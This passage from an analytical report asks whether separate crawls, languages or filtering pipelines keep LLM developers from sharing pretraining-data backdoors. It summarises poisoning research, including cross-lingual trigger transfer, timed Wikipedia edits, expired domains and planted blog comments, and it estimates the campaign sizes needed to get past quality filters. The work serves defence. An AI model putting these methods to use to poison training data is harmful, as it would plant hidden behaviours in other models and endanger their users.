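By following links, a crawler soon finds far more addresses than it can fetch, so the operator needs a rule for what to fetch first. Common Crawl relies mainly on harmonic centrality, a score for how easily one can reach a site by following links:

score of a site = sum, over all other sites, of 1 ÷ (number of links on the shortest path from that site to this one).

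A site with direct links from 100 others, and with 1,000 more two links away, scores 100 + 500 = 600 from those alone.

A second crawler can start from different pages, but it follows the same links. If its operator also favours well-linked sites, it will rank many of the same sites highly. These rankings change little over time. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) compared Common Crawl's site rankings over gaps of up to 15 months and found correlations of 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. Ostendorff also simulated crawls limited to 10% of the available pages. Choosing sites by centrality, a measure of how well linked they are, covered 223 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .de), compared with 422 when sites were chosen at random.

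Paris and colleagues estimated the size of the common part by modeling the domains that Common Crawl could visit as a stable core, which every crawl captures, and a changing remainder, of which each crawl captures only some. When they fitted the model to 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025, the core came to about 40% of domains.

Suppose two independent crawlers both captured a core of that size, and each added its own random tenth of the other domains. Each would cover 46% of all domains, and 88% of the domains in one crawl would also be in the other. Two crawlers of the same size that chose domains entirely at random would share only 46%. The core makes up a larger share of each crawl when the crawlers capture fewer of the other domains.

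This calculation assumes that both crawlers have the same core, which nobody seems to have tested. Paris and colleagues describe the core as the well-linked addresses that any reasonable crawler would keep visible, but they measured how closely Common Crawl's own crawls resemble one another. They also fitted the model to the German Academic Web, which starts every crawl from about 150 academic homepages and works outwards, and got a core of only 6%. That may be partly because they counted individual addresses there instead of whole domains, so the figure isn't comparable with the one for Common Crawl.

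Crawlers designed for training data could also converge on many of the same sites if their developers used similar quality classifiers to decide where to crawl more deeply. Ostendorff proposes sampling three pages from each site and crawling further where a classifier scores the sample highly. In his simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every site to the same depth.

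Still, Common Crawl misses some good text. Ostendorff estimates that one crawl in 2024 skipped 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses Common Crawl already knew, many of them from news publishers and scholarly repositories. A developer could collect these pages and have text that others lack. At the 1,000 tokens per page he assumes, they would total 58 billion tokens, well under 1% of the more than 10 trillion that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra.

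### Alternatives to Common Crawl

HPLT, a European project, draws partly on crawls held by the Internet Archive. In the Arabic table, HPLT 2.0 kept the smallest share of its documents, slightly less than FineWeb-2 or C4, and it has more than 5 billion Arabic tokens in common with FineWeb-2. Its share should have been larger if the Internet Archive's crawls covered a very different part of the web. In Turkish and Hindi, the share it kept was again close to C4's. Because HPLT also uses Common Crawl, these figures can't isolate the Internet Archive's contribution, but they give no sign that adding its crawls makes a dataset distinctive.

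There seem to be no published figures on how much Common Crawl overlaps with ClueWeb22, a research collection of 10 billion web documents, or with the Open Web Index, a European effort to build a public index of the web. Estimating either overlap would be a useful test of whether independent crawlers converge on the same pages.

The most distinctive datasets use a different kind of material. FinePDFs, which kept 98.5% of its Arabic documents, is text from PDF files. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large collection of openly licensed text, much of it from outside the crawled web, and reports an overlap of less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb. The exception is ArabicWeb24, a web dataset that kept 93.8%, which Alrashed and Orabona attribute to a pipeline that keeps good text other pipelines drop.

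A developer who wants different data from other developers will therefore probably get more from changing the type of source than from running another general crawler. PDFs and old books also have the advantage that strangers can't add comments to them, although anyone can upload a new PDF.

### What a different crawler lets in

The best real-world evidence on how crawlers handle planted text comes from propaganda. In *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for pages from known influence operations. The lab then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without chat training, the first sentence of an article to see whether the model would complete the rest.

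The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes a huge number of articles. In November 2024 Common Crawl held 37 articles from its English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000. If a pipeline discarded 99% of them, 400 would still remain. The lab thinks Common Crawl's software had probably begun to rate the site more highly. The lab could not test whether models had absorbed the material, because most of it appeared after December 2023, when Llama's training data ends.

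Common Crawl missed most of the content from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that distributes state media. Glassbridge's articles, like most web advertisements, load only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript, so Common Crawl saved empty pages. The lab checked several and found no article text. Common Crawl did save the press releases on these sites, which did not depend on JavaScript, and Llama could reproduce one about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary almost word for word.

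But being in the archive did not ensure that Llama could reproduce a page. Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation, and the lab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. An article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, on alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine appeared in the archive at least 17 times that year, and Llama completed it nearly verbatim. Meta's filters may have removed the first site and kept the article, but this kind of test can't show whether they did. A model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, and Meta may have obtained the RT article from somewhere other than Common Crawl.

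Counts by domain can also exaggerate the problem. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains linked to Pravda and found nearly 2 million matches for 2024 alone. He judged only 2.68% of the matches to be hardcore propaganda. About two-thirds of the matches he analysed were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers called Pravda, so the search may have picked up a lot of ordinary journalism.

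The Glassbridge result is the most relevant to separate crawls. A developer who replaced Common Crawl with a crawler that runs JavaScript would collect the articles that Common Crawl missed, but would avoid planted text that site owners have removed and that survives only in old snapshots. Whether this makes the developer safer depends on how attackers plant their text, and they can adapt to any crawler whose behaviour they know.

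Moving to private crawls would also rule out audits like DFRLab's, which was possible only because Common Crawl's index is open to anyone. Outsiders can't search what GPTBot or ClaudeBot has collected, so if developers each relied on a private crawl, one researcher could no longer find a campaign and warn them all.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Two older attacks, which Carlini and colleagues described in 2024, relied on many developers using the same source. Some datasets, mainly collections of images, are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. If a listed domain's registration lapses, a new owner can serve different content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The other attack used Wikipedia's regular snapshots. An edit made just before a snapshot can end up in the copy developers download, even if a volunteer reverses it a few minutes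 later.

Both problems have simple remedies. A dataset's maintainers can publish a digital fingerprint of each item, so that anyone downloading it can check whether the content has changed. Common Crawl and FineWeb avoid this problem by distributing the saved text itself, which a later owner of the domain can't alter. Wikipedia could save articles in an unpredictable order or leave out very recent edits. It isn't clear how many maintainers have adopted these measures.

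Separate web crawls would do little against the Wikipedia attack, since most developers will want Wikipedia whatever else they use. Using Wikipedia snapshots from different dates might help, because an edit that lasted a few minutes would reach only the developers whose snapshot included it. Developers would lose almost no text by choosing one date over another. Using different monthly snapshots of Common Crawl might also protect against a short campaign, but developers who pool a hundred of them lose that protection.

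### Licences and blocking

Website owners can already treat developers differently. They can use a file called robots.txt to set separate rules for each crawler about which parts of a site it may visit. Publishers can also use a separate setting, Google-Extended, to keep their pages out of the training of future Gemini models, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. They can sell access too, and OpenAI has partnerships that may include archives closed to the public.

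Some sites, though, block several crawlers. AppleInsider's *Apple insists its AI training is ethical and respects publishers* quotes a 2023 statement in which the BBC said it had taken steps to keep out crawlers like OpenAI's and Common Crawl's. Such a block removes the same pages from several training sets without making them differ. Where it can, OpenAI also applies sites' GPTBot blocks to public web datasets, so its copy of Common Crawl probably differs slightly from everyone else's.

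These differences mostly affect pages without planted text. A site owner who wants to influence AI models has no reason to block crawlers, and the Pravda network provides crawlers with a site map that makes its pages easier to find. Blocking therefore tends to remove text from established publishers and leave the planted text in place.

Exclusive licences have a similar weakness. Suppose two developers train on the same 10 trillion tokens, including 300 poisoned documents, and each then buys 2 trillion tokens that the other can't get. The overlap between their datasets falls from 100% to 83%, but each still has all 300 poisoned documents. Licensed text keeps developers from sharing backdoors only if it replaces open web text, and developers don't describe using it that way.

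An exclusive licence for a large forum would be more useful, because outsiders write nearly everything on it. If only one developer trained on the forum, a poisoning campaign there would reach only that developer's model. But exclusivity is hard to enforce. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude, and AIAL found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains the company had scraped. Forum posts also get copied to other sites, where any crawler can collect them.

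## Training on different languages

Developers could also train on different languages to try to keep a single campaign from reaching them all. If one developer trains on English and another on Danish, an attacker who wants a backdoor in both models has to run a separate campaign in each language, even if both developers started from the same crawl.

A model can't acquire a backdoor from text it isn't trained on. But a developer who trains mostly on Danish will probably add some English, and some of the poisoned English text will come with it. If there is enough of it to plant the backdoor, the safety of Danish users depends on whether the backdoor also works in Danish.

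### Whether a backdoor crosses from one language to another

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TuBA*, tested this by poisoning post-training data. They tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on 5,000 example requests and answers in each of 12 languages. They poisoned 20% of the examples in one language, or 1.7% of the whole set, to make the model give a hateful reply to any request ending in a specific bland sentence. Then they translated that sentence into the other languages and tried it there.

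The attack success rate was above 99% in the poisoned language, but how far the backdoor spread to other languages depended on which language was poisoned. Poisoning Chinese, for example, raised the rate above 50% in English and Vietnamese. Poisoning Portuguese and Vietnamese together gave an average rate of 71.3% across all 12 languages, with rates above 98% in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. German, Japanese, Korean and Thai were among the languages the attacks reached least, which He and colleagues attribute to those languages' absence from BLOOM's pretraining data.

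The backdoor spread much further in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team tuned the model on French or Chinese alone, again poisoning 20% of the examples so that it would refuse requests containing the trigger. Across the 12 languages, the backdoor's average success rate was 99.5% after French poisoning and 99.7% after Chinese. He and colleagues conclude that models that handle several languages better also transfer backdoors more readily. That may be true, but the comparison isn't fair, because BLOOM's tuning data included clean examples in the other languages and GPT-4o's did not.

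Later results were far more mixed. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) trained three models to rate the toxicity of text in six languages, and poisoned 3.3% of the data. The trigger was a short meaningless string, the same in every language. Their published averages include the poisoned language, but the table excludes it, so it shows only transfer to the other five.

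| Model | Average over all poisoned languages | After poisoning English | After poisoning Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | 66% | 94% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 21% | 17% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, the backdoor rarely worked outside the language in which it was planted. In Gemma, a backdoor planted in English worked in Hindi 92.6% of the time, but one planted in Hindi almost never worked in English. Three models are too few to tell how common this asymmetry is. If it is common, a developer who adds a little English to a corpus in another language could introduce a backdoor that works in both languages.

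Both experiments poisoned post-training data, in far higher proportions than an attacker could achieve in pretraining data. A developer therefore can't assume either that a backdoor will stay in its original language or that it will spread. Even a backdoor that works only in English may be enough for an attacker who can choose the input. For example, a Danish company's coding agent will still read English web pages, where the attacker can put the trigger.

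### Triggers that belong to no language

A made-up word like "velmarind" belongs to neither English nor Danish. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open French-English models whose developers planted two triggers of this kind during pretraining for safety researchers to study. Each trigger consists of three Latin words. One is meant to make the model switch from English to French, and the other from English to German. The developers put each trigger into 25,600 samples of ordinary English text that continued in the trigger's target language. Each sample appeared once among the 2 to 4 trillion tokens used to train the models.

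The team tested the triggers on 1,000 English documents from a later crawl and counted how often the model switched to the intended language.

| Model size | French trigger | German trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

A trigger can work very well even when it is in a different language from the surrounding text. Three Latin words are also unlikely to make a language filter reject an otherwise English page. The German trigger worked almost as well as the French one, although Godey and colleagues built the models for French and English.

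All the documents in the test were in English, so the results don't show whether the triggers also work in French text. The test also used 25,600 samples, about a hundred times the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor, so it doesn't show the minimum needed.

Researchers often plant language switches because they are harmless and easy to measure. Souly and colleagues chose one for their second experiment partly because they could test it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor for harmful answers can only be tested after safety training. Apertus, the Swiss model, also contains such triggers, according to *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026).

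An attacker can also make a language itself the trigger for a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such attack, called BadLingual, in which users who write in German, for instance, get biased or wrong answers while everyone else gets normal ones. A developer who tests the model only in English would miss a backdoor triggered by German.

Training agents on different languages does very little to keep them from sharing a backdoor. The file-path trigger and the typed command in the agent experiment look the same whether the user writes in French or Danish. An attacker therefore doesn't need a different trigger for each language, but still has to get documents containing the trigger and command past each developer's language filter.

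### How separate the languages' webs are

Text in different languages can still come from the same crawl. Gaperon's English and French web text both come from Common Crawl, so a weakness in how that archive captures pages could affect both.

Machine translation connects the languages more directly. Many websites publish automatic translations of their own pages, and translation software often leaves invented words and lines of code unchanged. A poisoned English page could therefore end up in a Danish corpus with its trigger intact. The near-copy searches described earlier would miss the pair, because a page and its translation share few strings of characters. Developers also add translated text deliberately, and Gaperon's training data includes texts paired with their translations. It isn't clear how much planted text crosses between languages in these ways. Some campaigns, such as the Pravda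 network, publish in several languages themselves.

Most models also share a lot of English and code in their training data, whatever other languages their developers add. Programmers everywhere use public code repositories, and much of the documentation there is in English. The poisoned text in the DeepSeek R1 case came from such repositories, so DeepSeek's location in a country with a different main language evidently didn't keep it out.

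Other languages also have much less text. After near-copies were removed, Gaperon's French web data came to 822 billion tokens, about a sixth of the 4.83 trillion in its English source, and French has more text than most languages. Filters are often weaker too. As He and colleagues note, most were developed for languages with plenty of text and don't clean the others effectively.

With less text overall, one publisher can supply a large part of it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for the websites of state media, which they define broadly enough to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These are their figures for five of the languages in FineWeb-2:

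| Language | Share of pages from state media | Part of that share from government-controlled outlets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

State media accounted for only 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese ones, because those languages have so much other text. A large share does not necessarily indicate propaganda, as the Norwegian figure shows.

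Planting a backdoor may depend more on the number of pages an attacker controls than on their share of the training text. A government with its own news sites probably has more than enough pages in almost any language. FineWeb-2, for example, contains 852,000 pages from Belarusian state outlets. The share matters more for a model's opinions, which depend on how much other text the model reads on the same subject.

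### What state-coordinated media did to Chinese-language answers

*State media control influences large language models* (2026) provides the best evidence of one actor's text reaching several developers' models through one language. Waight, Yang and colleagues collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes approved content. They then searched the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX for long passages that matched the wording of these articles.

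About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a filter that blocked those domains would have missed most of the matching text. Counts by domain, like those of Li and colleagues, can therefore be far too low. Twelve percent of 1.64% is about 0.2%, the same as their figure for Chinese, although the two teams studied different datasets.

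Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had been trained on this material by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. Both companies therefore seem to have trained on text that one government coordinated, although neither builds its models mainly for Chinese users.

The team also tested the effect of such text on Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and relatively little Chinese in its training data. They continued its pretraining on scripted articles, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China's government were more favourable than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages also made its answers more favourable, but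 by less.

Instruction tuning removed most of the planted brand preferences that Graf and colleagues tested, but here the effect survived post-training. One possible reason is that the post-training was in English and the questions were in Chinese. Another is that the articles came at the very end of pretraining, when they may have had more influence than they would have earlier.

Some of the effect spread beyond Chinese, including to English. Apart from Chinese in traditional characters, it was strongest in Japanese and then Korean, the same order as their token overlap with simplified Chinese. This is the closest pretraining result to the backdoor transfer experiments, and it suggests that what a model learns in one language stays partly within that language. But the result concerns opinions, and a trigger that is the same string in every language could spread differently.

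Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China and judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries, each with a language spoken mostly within that country, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. The last result is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that each study alone could have a more innocent explanation.

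They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. This complicates training on different languages, because a developer who wanted to differ from everyone else would also choose a scarce language confined to one country.

A developer can filter text in such a language more strictly. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian text on topics where crawled pages lean towards the official view because the state suppresses opposing ones. This should reduce one-sided opinions, but it would not catch a backdoor trigger planted in a page on an unrelated topic, such as gardening.

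### What separation by language would require

Adding Danish text to an English corpus has the same weakness as adding exclusively licensed text: all the poisoned English pages are still there.

Replacing English is more effective. If the developer in the earlier example, with 310 poisoned pages, kept a random tenth of its English documents and replaced the rest with Danish, about 31 of those pages would remain. An attacker writing in English would then need ten times as many attempts to reach this developer. Any other method of discarding nine-tenths of the poisoned pages would have the same effect. A determined attacker might still make that many attempts, or start writing in Danish.

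To rule out an English campaign completely, the developer would have to exclude English pages, translations of them, and code with English comments or documentation from both pretraining and post-training. That would make the model much less capable, and developers of coding agents can hardly leave out code. Excluding only English prose would prevent attacks through English blog comments but not through public code repositories.

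## Filtering the same web in different ways

Developers who want to keep using English and Common Crawl can still get different text by filtering the crawl differently. This is probably the easiest kind of diversity to arrange, because every developer has to filter anyway. Filtering pipelines also discard most of the crawl, so two of them could in principle keep almost entirely different pages.

### One page through the pipeline

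Suppose an attacker writes one of the forty comments below a blog post about pruning apple trees. Common Crawl saves the page, and every developer who uses the archive starts from the same copy.

An extractor first separates a web page's readable text from its code. The developer can choose one that drops comments, and the choice also affects how much other text it extracts. In *Nemotron-CC*, a paper on an NVIDIA dataset, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) got 29% more high-quality text from 13 snapshots with jusText than with Trafilatura.

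The next step applies simple rules to remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. When Graf and colleagues ran pages with planted comments through the Dolma 3 pipeline, 28.8% passed this step. The pass rate depends heavily on the thresholds. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, relaxed the usual rules for a dataset of 2 trillion tokens because they were discarding good technical text. They removed five rules, cut the minimum length from 50 words to 25, and let pages about mathematics, science and code skip this step. Their rules kept 87.3% of documents, while the traditional ones would have kept 32.6%. Looser rules presumably also let in more poisoned pages.

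Developers have less room to differ on the language filter. Dolma 3 requires a probability above 0.65 that a page is in English and CuraWeb requires 0.5, but a post plainly in English will pass either. The quality classifier, which comes next, matters most. It is usually a small model that scores how closely a page resembles text the developer considers good. In the test by Graf and colleagues, 40.4% of the remaining pages passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier.

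The apple-tree post probably appears in many snapshots, so the developer also has to remove duplicates. Some developers do this only within each batch of data. Su and colleagues estimate that around 80% of both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational value, consists of near-copies. A single planted comment could therefore enter such a dataset several times. It is unclear whether repeated copies count towards the poison threshold in the same way as separate documents.

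When developers remove duplicates, they also decide which copy to keep. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) found in *Data, Data Everywhere* that models were more accurate when duplicate removal favoured older sources over recent ones. A developer who keeps the oldest copy of the post will lose any comment added later. But favouring older copies also improves the model, so every developer has the same reason to do it, and it may do little to make their data differ.

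Finally, some developers have a language model rewrite the page.

Except for extraction and rewriting, these steps mostly keep or discard a page based on its whole text, so whether a planted comment gets through depends mainly on the post above it. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of extracted pages passed all the filters with their original comments, compared with 5.5% after the team replaced those comments with poison, a difference they did not consider significant.

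### How differently pipelines select

Su and colleagues compared two widely used quality classifiers on one Common Crawl snapshot. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scores educational value. The DCLM classifier looks for text that resembles example instructions and answers, or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Together they rated 11.4 million documents as high quality:

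| Rated high quality by | Documents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both classifiers | 1.15 million | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu only | 4.02 million | 35.4% |
| DCLM only | 6.18 million | 54.4% |

Of the 1,000 domains that supplied the most high-quality documents under each classifier, only 368 were on both lists.

The classifiers still agree more often than chance would predict. DCLM rated 22% of the documents that FineWeb-Edu chose as high quality, compared with 11% of all text in a larger sample. If the two classifiers' choices were unrelated, these percentages would be roughly equal. Some of the shared domains also let outsiders publish, including the blogging platform wordpress.com, which supplied the most documents under both classifiers.

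Ostendorff compared more classifiers in the crawling study of October 2026, using ten to score 3 million pages from 532,628 sites. About half of the variation in scores was between sites rather than between pages on the same site, so choosing a classifier largely means choosing sites.

He then checked whether the classifiers favoured the same sites as the filter behind GneissWeb, an IBM dataset. He measured agreement on a scale from −1 (the reverse ranking) to 1 (the same ranking), with 0 meaning no relationship. NVIDIA's Nemotron classifiers scored 0.53 to 0.54, FineWeb-Edu 0.29 and DCLM −0.06. In a smaller sample of 462,494 pages, DCLM and Nemotron's quality classifier had a correlation of −0.46, so they tended to rank pages in opposite orders.

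Much of that disagreement may be due to language. The samples contained pages in many languages, and the DCLM classifier, which was trained on English text, gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005. A normal English pipeline removes non-English pages, so Su and colleagues' comparison, which used English text, is a better guide to how much two developers' selections would differ.

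Researchers can also measure differences between finished datasets by training a model to guess which one a passage came from. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, did this with open datasets that all come from Common Crawl. Their model identified the source of 74.8% of passages from C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, compared with a third for random guessing. With C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, it reached 94.1%. Two machine-learning researchers who tried to tell C4 from FineWeb were right 63% of the time, compared with 88% for the model.

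These accuracies exaggerate how much the content differs, because the classifier relies partly on formatting. DCLM's extractor, for example, often puts blank lines between sentences. When Mansour and Heckel stripped the formatting from C4 and FineWeb, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. Two developers could train on the same poisoned pages and still have datasets that a classifier easily tells apart.

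The method may be more useful for finding hidden similarities. Text generated by a model carries traces of its training data, and Mansour and Heckel could use this text to estimate the mixture of sources in that data. They also found that GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3's answers to one set of prompts were unusually hard to tell apart, possibly because DeepSeek's fine-tuning data included GPT-4o's answers.

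Pipelines clearly select different text, but different pages can plant the same backdoor, as in the earlier example of two pipelines. Different filtering can keep two developers from sharing a backdoor only if it changes how many of the campaign's pages get in, as when one developer drops all comments and the other keeps them.

### Shared tools and shared goals

Many developers build their pipelines partly from existing tools and methods. For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues followed the DCLM and FineWeb protocols in the early steps so that their results would be comparable. They used the same public extractor as DCLM, a ready-made language classifier and public lists of sites to block. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), which describes a model for English and Indian languages, reports filtering with NVIDIA's open toolkit, NeMo Curator, and with ready-made and custom classifiers. NVIDIA has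 put the recipe for Nemotron-CC in the same toolkit.

Developers who train their own classifiers often use the same documents or similar grading models. Su and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same 460,000 documents that the FineWeb-Edu team had used, although they had different models grade them. Godey and colleagues trained a classifier for Gaperon on grades from a Llama 3.1 model, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier was also trained on a Llama model's grades. If two developers use similar models to grade text, they are likely to get similar grades.

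Some developers train their own classifiers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that existing classifiers agreed only weakly with its developers' quality judgments, so they trained a new one. They still evaluated classifiers mainly as most developers do, by training models on the selected data and measuring the results. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that classifiers trained on different examples of good text all made selections that leaned towards benchmark datasets. Developers who want high scores on the same benchmarks therefore have a reason to choose similar text, even if they share no tools.

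How far this applies to the leading closed developers is unknown, since most don't disclose how they turn raw data into a training set.

Public tools also let attackers test text before planting it. A private classifier would prevent that, but the benefit may be small, because Graf and colleagues found that repeated testing did not significantly raise the share of planted comments that survived filtering. This is probably because the filtering depends mostly on the page around the comment, which the attacker can't change. The result therefore may not hold for pages that an attacker owns.

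### What rewriting removes

Rewriting pages makes a bigger difference than the choice of classifier, at least for some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds in pages that had already passed every filter, using at least 250 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and checked what poison remained.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Pages where it did |
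| --- | --- | --- |
| Question with a trigger, answered with gibberish | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Question with a trigger, answered by repeating the question | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful question with a trigger, answered unsafely | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | The unsafe answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing preserves meaning, so it tends to drop a meaningless string and keep a fluent claim. This helps against backdoors, because a model can't learn to connect a trigger with a behaviour if the trigger is gone. Suppose two developers each have 310 pages with the unsafe-answer poison, and one of them rewrites everything. About 21 of that developer's pages would still contain the trigger, far below any threshold measured so far, while the other developer would still have 310. If the pages contained brand claims instead,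 about 200 would still contain them after rewriting, and both models might pick up the preference.

All the triggers in this test were artificial strings. Nobody seems to have tested whether rewriting also removes an ordinary company name in a file path, the other kind of trigger in the agent experiment. A careful paraphrase would probably keep the company's name, so rewriting may give much less protection against this type of trigger, which worked best on agents.

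Rewriting also protects developers only if they discard the original text. Nemotron-CC's developers rewrote their best pages mainly to get more training text out of them, and they kept the originals, along with any triggers those contained. The dataset has 4.4 trillion tokens of original text and 1.9 trillion of rewritten text.

The same distinction applies to filters generally. One pipeline may remove almost all gibberish, odd strings and visible errors, while another may let them through. In the earlier comparison, DCLM kept 0.1% of error-filled text and C4 kept half. Using different pipelines can therefore keep developers from sharing this kind of poison. Fluent text on an ordinary page has few features that a quality filter would catch, so each pipeline will probably keep roughly the same share of it as of everything else.

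### When a stricter filter protects its user

A stricter filter can protect the developer who uses it, even if it is just as likely to remove a poisoned page as any other. Whether it does depends on the size of the poisoning campaign.

Two developers could use the same crawl, extractor, rules and language filter but different quality classifiers. Suppose the first developer's classifier keeps 47.1% of pages, as in the test by Graf and colleagues, and the second's keeps 10%, which is about as strict as the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. With the other rates unchanged, an attempt to plant a comment has a 0.134% chance of getting it into the first developer's training set and a 0.028% chance of getting it into the second's. The threshold is 250 pages.

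| Attempts | Poisoned pages, usual filter | Poisoned pages, strict filter | Models with the backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 67 | 14 | Neither |
| 231,000 | 310 | 66 | Only the first |
| 1,000,000 | 1,340 | 284 | Both |

In every row, the strict filter removes 79% of the poison that the usual filter lets through, but this changes the outcome only in the middle row. In the top row the second developer was already safe, and in the bottom row the model gets the backdoor anyway.

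In campaigns of between about 186,000 and 880,000 attempts, the strict filter protects the second developer's model from a backdoor that the first developer's model would pick up. This wide range would be a real obstacle to an attacker who had planned only for the first developer. If planting the backdoor takes more than 250 short comments, both ends of the range rise in proportion. As in the earlier comparison of C4, FineWeb and DCLM, though, the protection comes from the filter's strictness, not from the difference between the filters. If the first developer adopted the same strict filter, both models would escape the middle campaign.

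Relaxing a filter has the opposite effect. If a third developer loosened the rules as much as CuraWeb did and changed nothing else, and the pass rate rose as much for poisoned pages as for other documents, a campaign would reach the threshold after only about 70,000 attempts. The developers' data would differ more than before, but the third developer would be much easier to attack.

### Combining classifiers

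Strict filters discard a lot of usable text, so developers have started combining classifiers to recover some of it. An opponent of the proposal could reasonably say that this will erase the differences between pipelines.

Su and colleagues ran three classifiers and gave each document the highest of its three scores. On their own, the classifiers rated 9%, 11% and 14% of the text as high quality. Together they rated 25% as high quality, and models trained on the larger selection did slightly better on average across ten benchmarks. A developer who combines classifiers this way keeps almost all the text that a developer using any one of them would keep. If several developers combine the same public classifiers, they end up with the same selection.

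The loss of strictness is probably a bigger problem than the loss of variety. If the second developer in the example kept 25% of pages instead of 10%, the number of attempts needed to plant the backdoor would fall from about 880,000 to 350,000. Even if the added classifiers were private and unlike anyone else's, a larger share of the poisoned pages would get in.

Developers may also use quality scores to decide when a model trains on a document rather than whether it does. For the first 9 trillion tokens of a training run, Su and colleagues used all the crawled text they had rated medium or better, about 70% of the total. For the last 6 trillion, they used only the crawled text with the highest rating. If 70% of pages were kept, the campaign of 231,000 attempts would put about 460 poisoned pages in the training set. Two developers could disagree completely about which pages are best and still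 train on most of the same ones.

A developer can also combine pipelines in the opposite way, by keeping only the text that several of them keep. Alrashed and Orabona did this with their Arabic, Turkish and Hindi datasets, reasoning that text kept by different teams is more likely to be good. For Arabic, this left 54.1 billion tokens out of 177.8 billion, and a model trained on those tokens did better than one trained on the best single dataset.

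This makes developers' data more alike, since everything that remains is in at least two public datasets. But it could also remove a lot of poison. In the earlier example of two independent pipelines, each training set had about 310 poisoned pages, and the two sets shared only 12. A developer who kept only the pages that passed both pipelines would have just those 12, well below the threshold.

Real pipelines agree more than independent ones would, so more than 12 would get through. The matching would also have to be stricter than Alrashed and Orabona's, which can treat a page with a short planted comment as a copy of the same page without it. Even so, a developer who uses several pipelines as successive checks may get more protection from their differences than a group of developers who each use one.

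## What N-version programming found about independent failure

In the earlier example, the figure of only 12 shared poisoned pages depends on the assumption that the two pipelines made their decisions independently. Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear reactors once made a similar assumption, that separately written programs would fail independently, and they have spent decades testing it.

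In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and a voter selects the majority output. One version's mistake does no harm as long as most of the others handle that input correctly.

How much this gains depends on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. For a program that runs once a second, the chance of a failure within an hour is then about 1 in 100 million, as Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in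 100. Butler and Finelli add that testing could not confirm independence at this level, because testers would have to show that each pair of versions fails together even more rarely than the whole system is allowed to fail, which would take far longer than any practical test.

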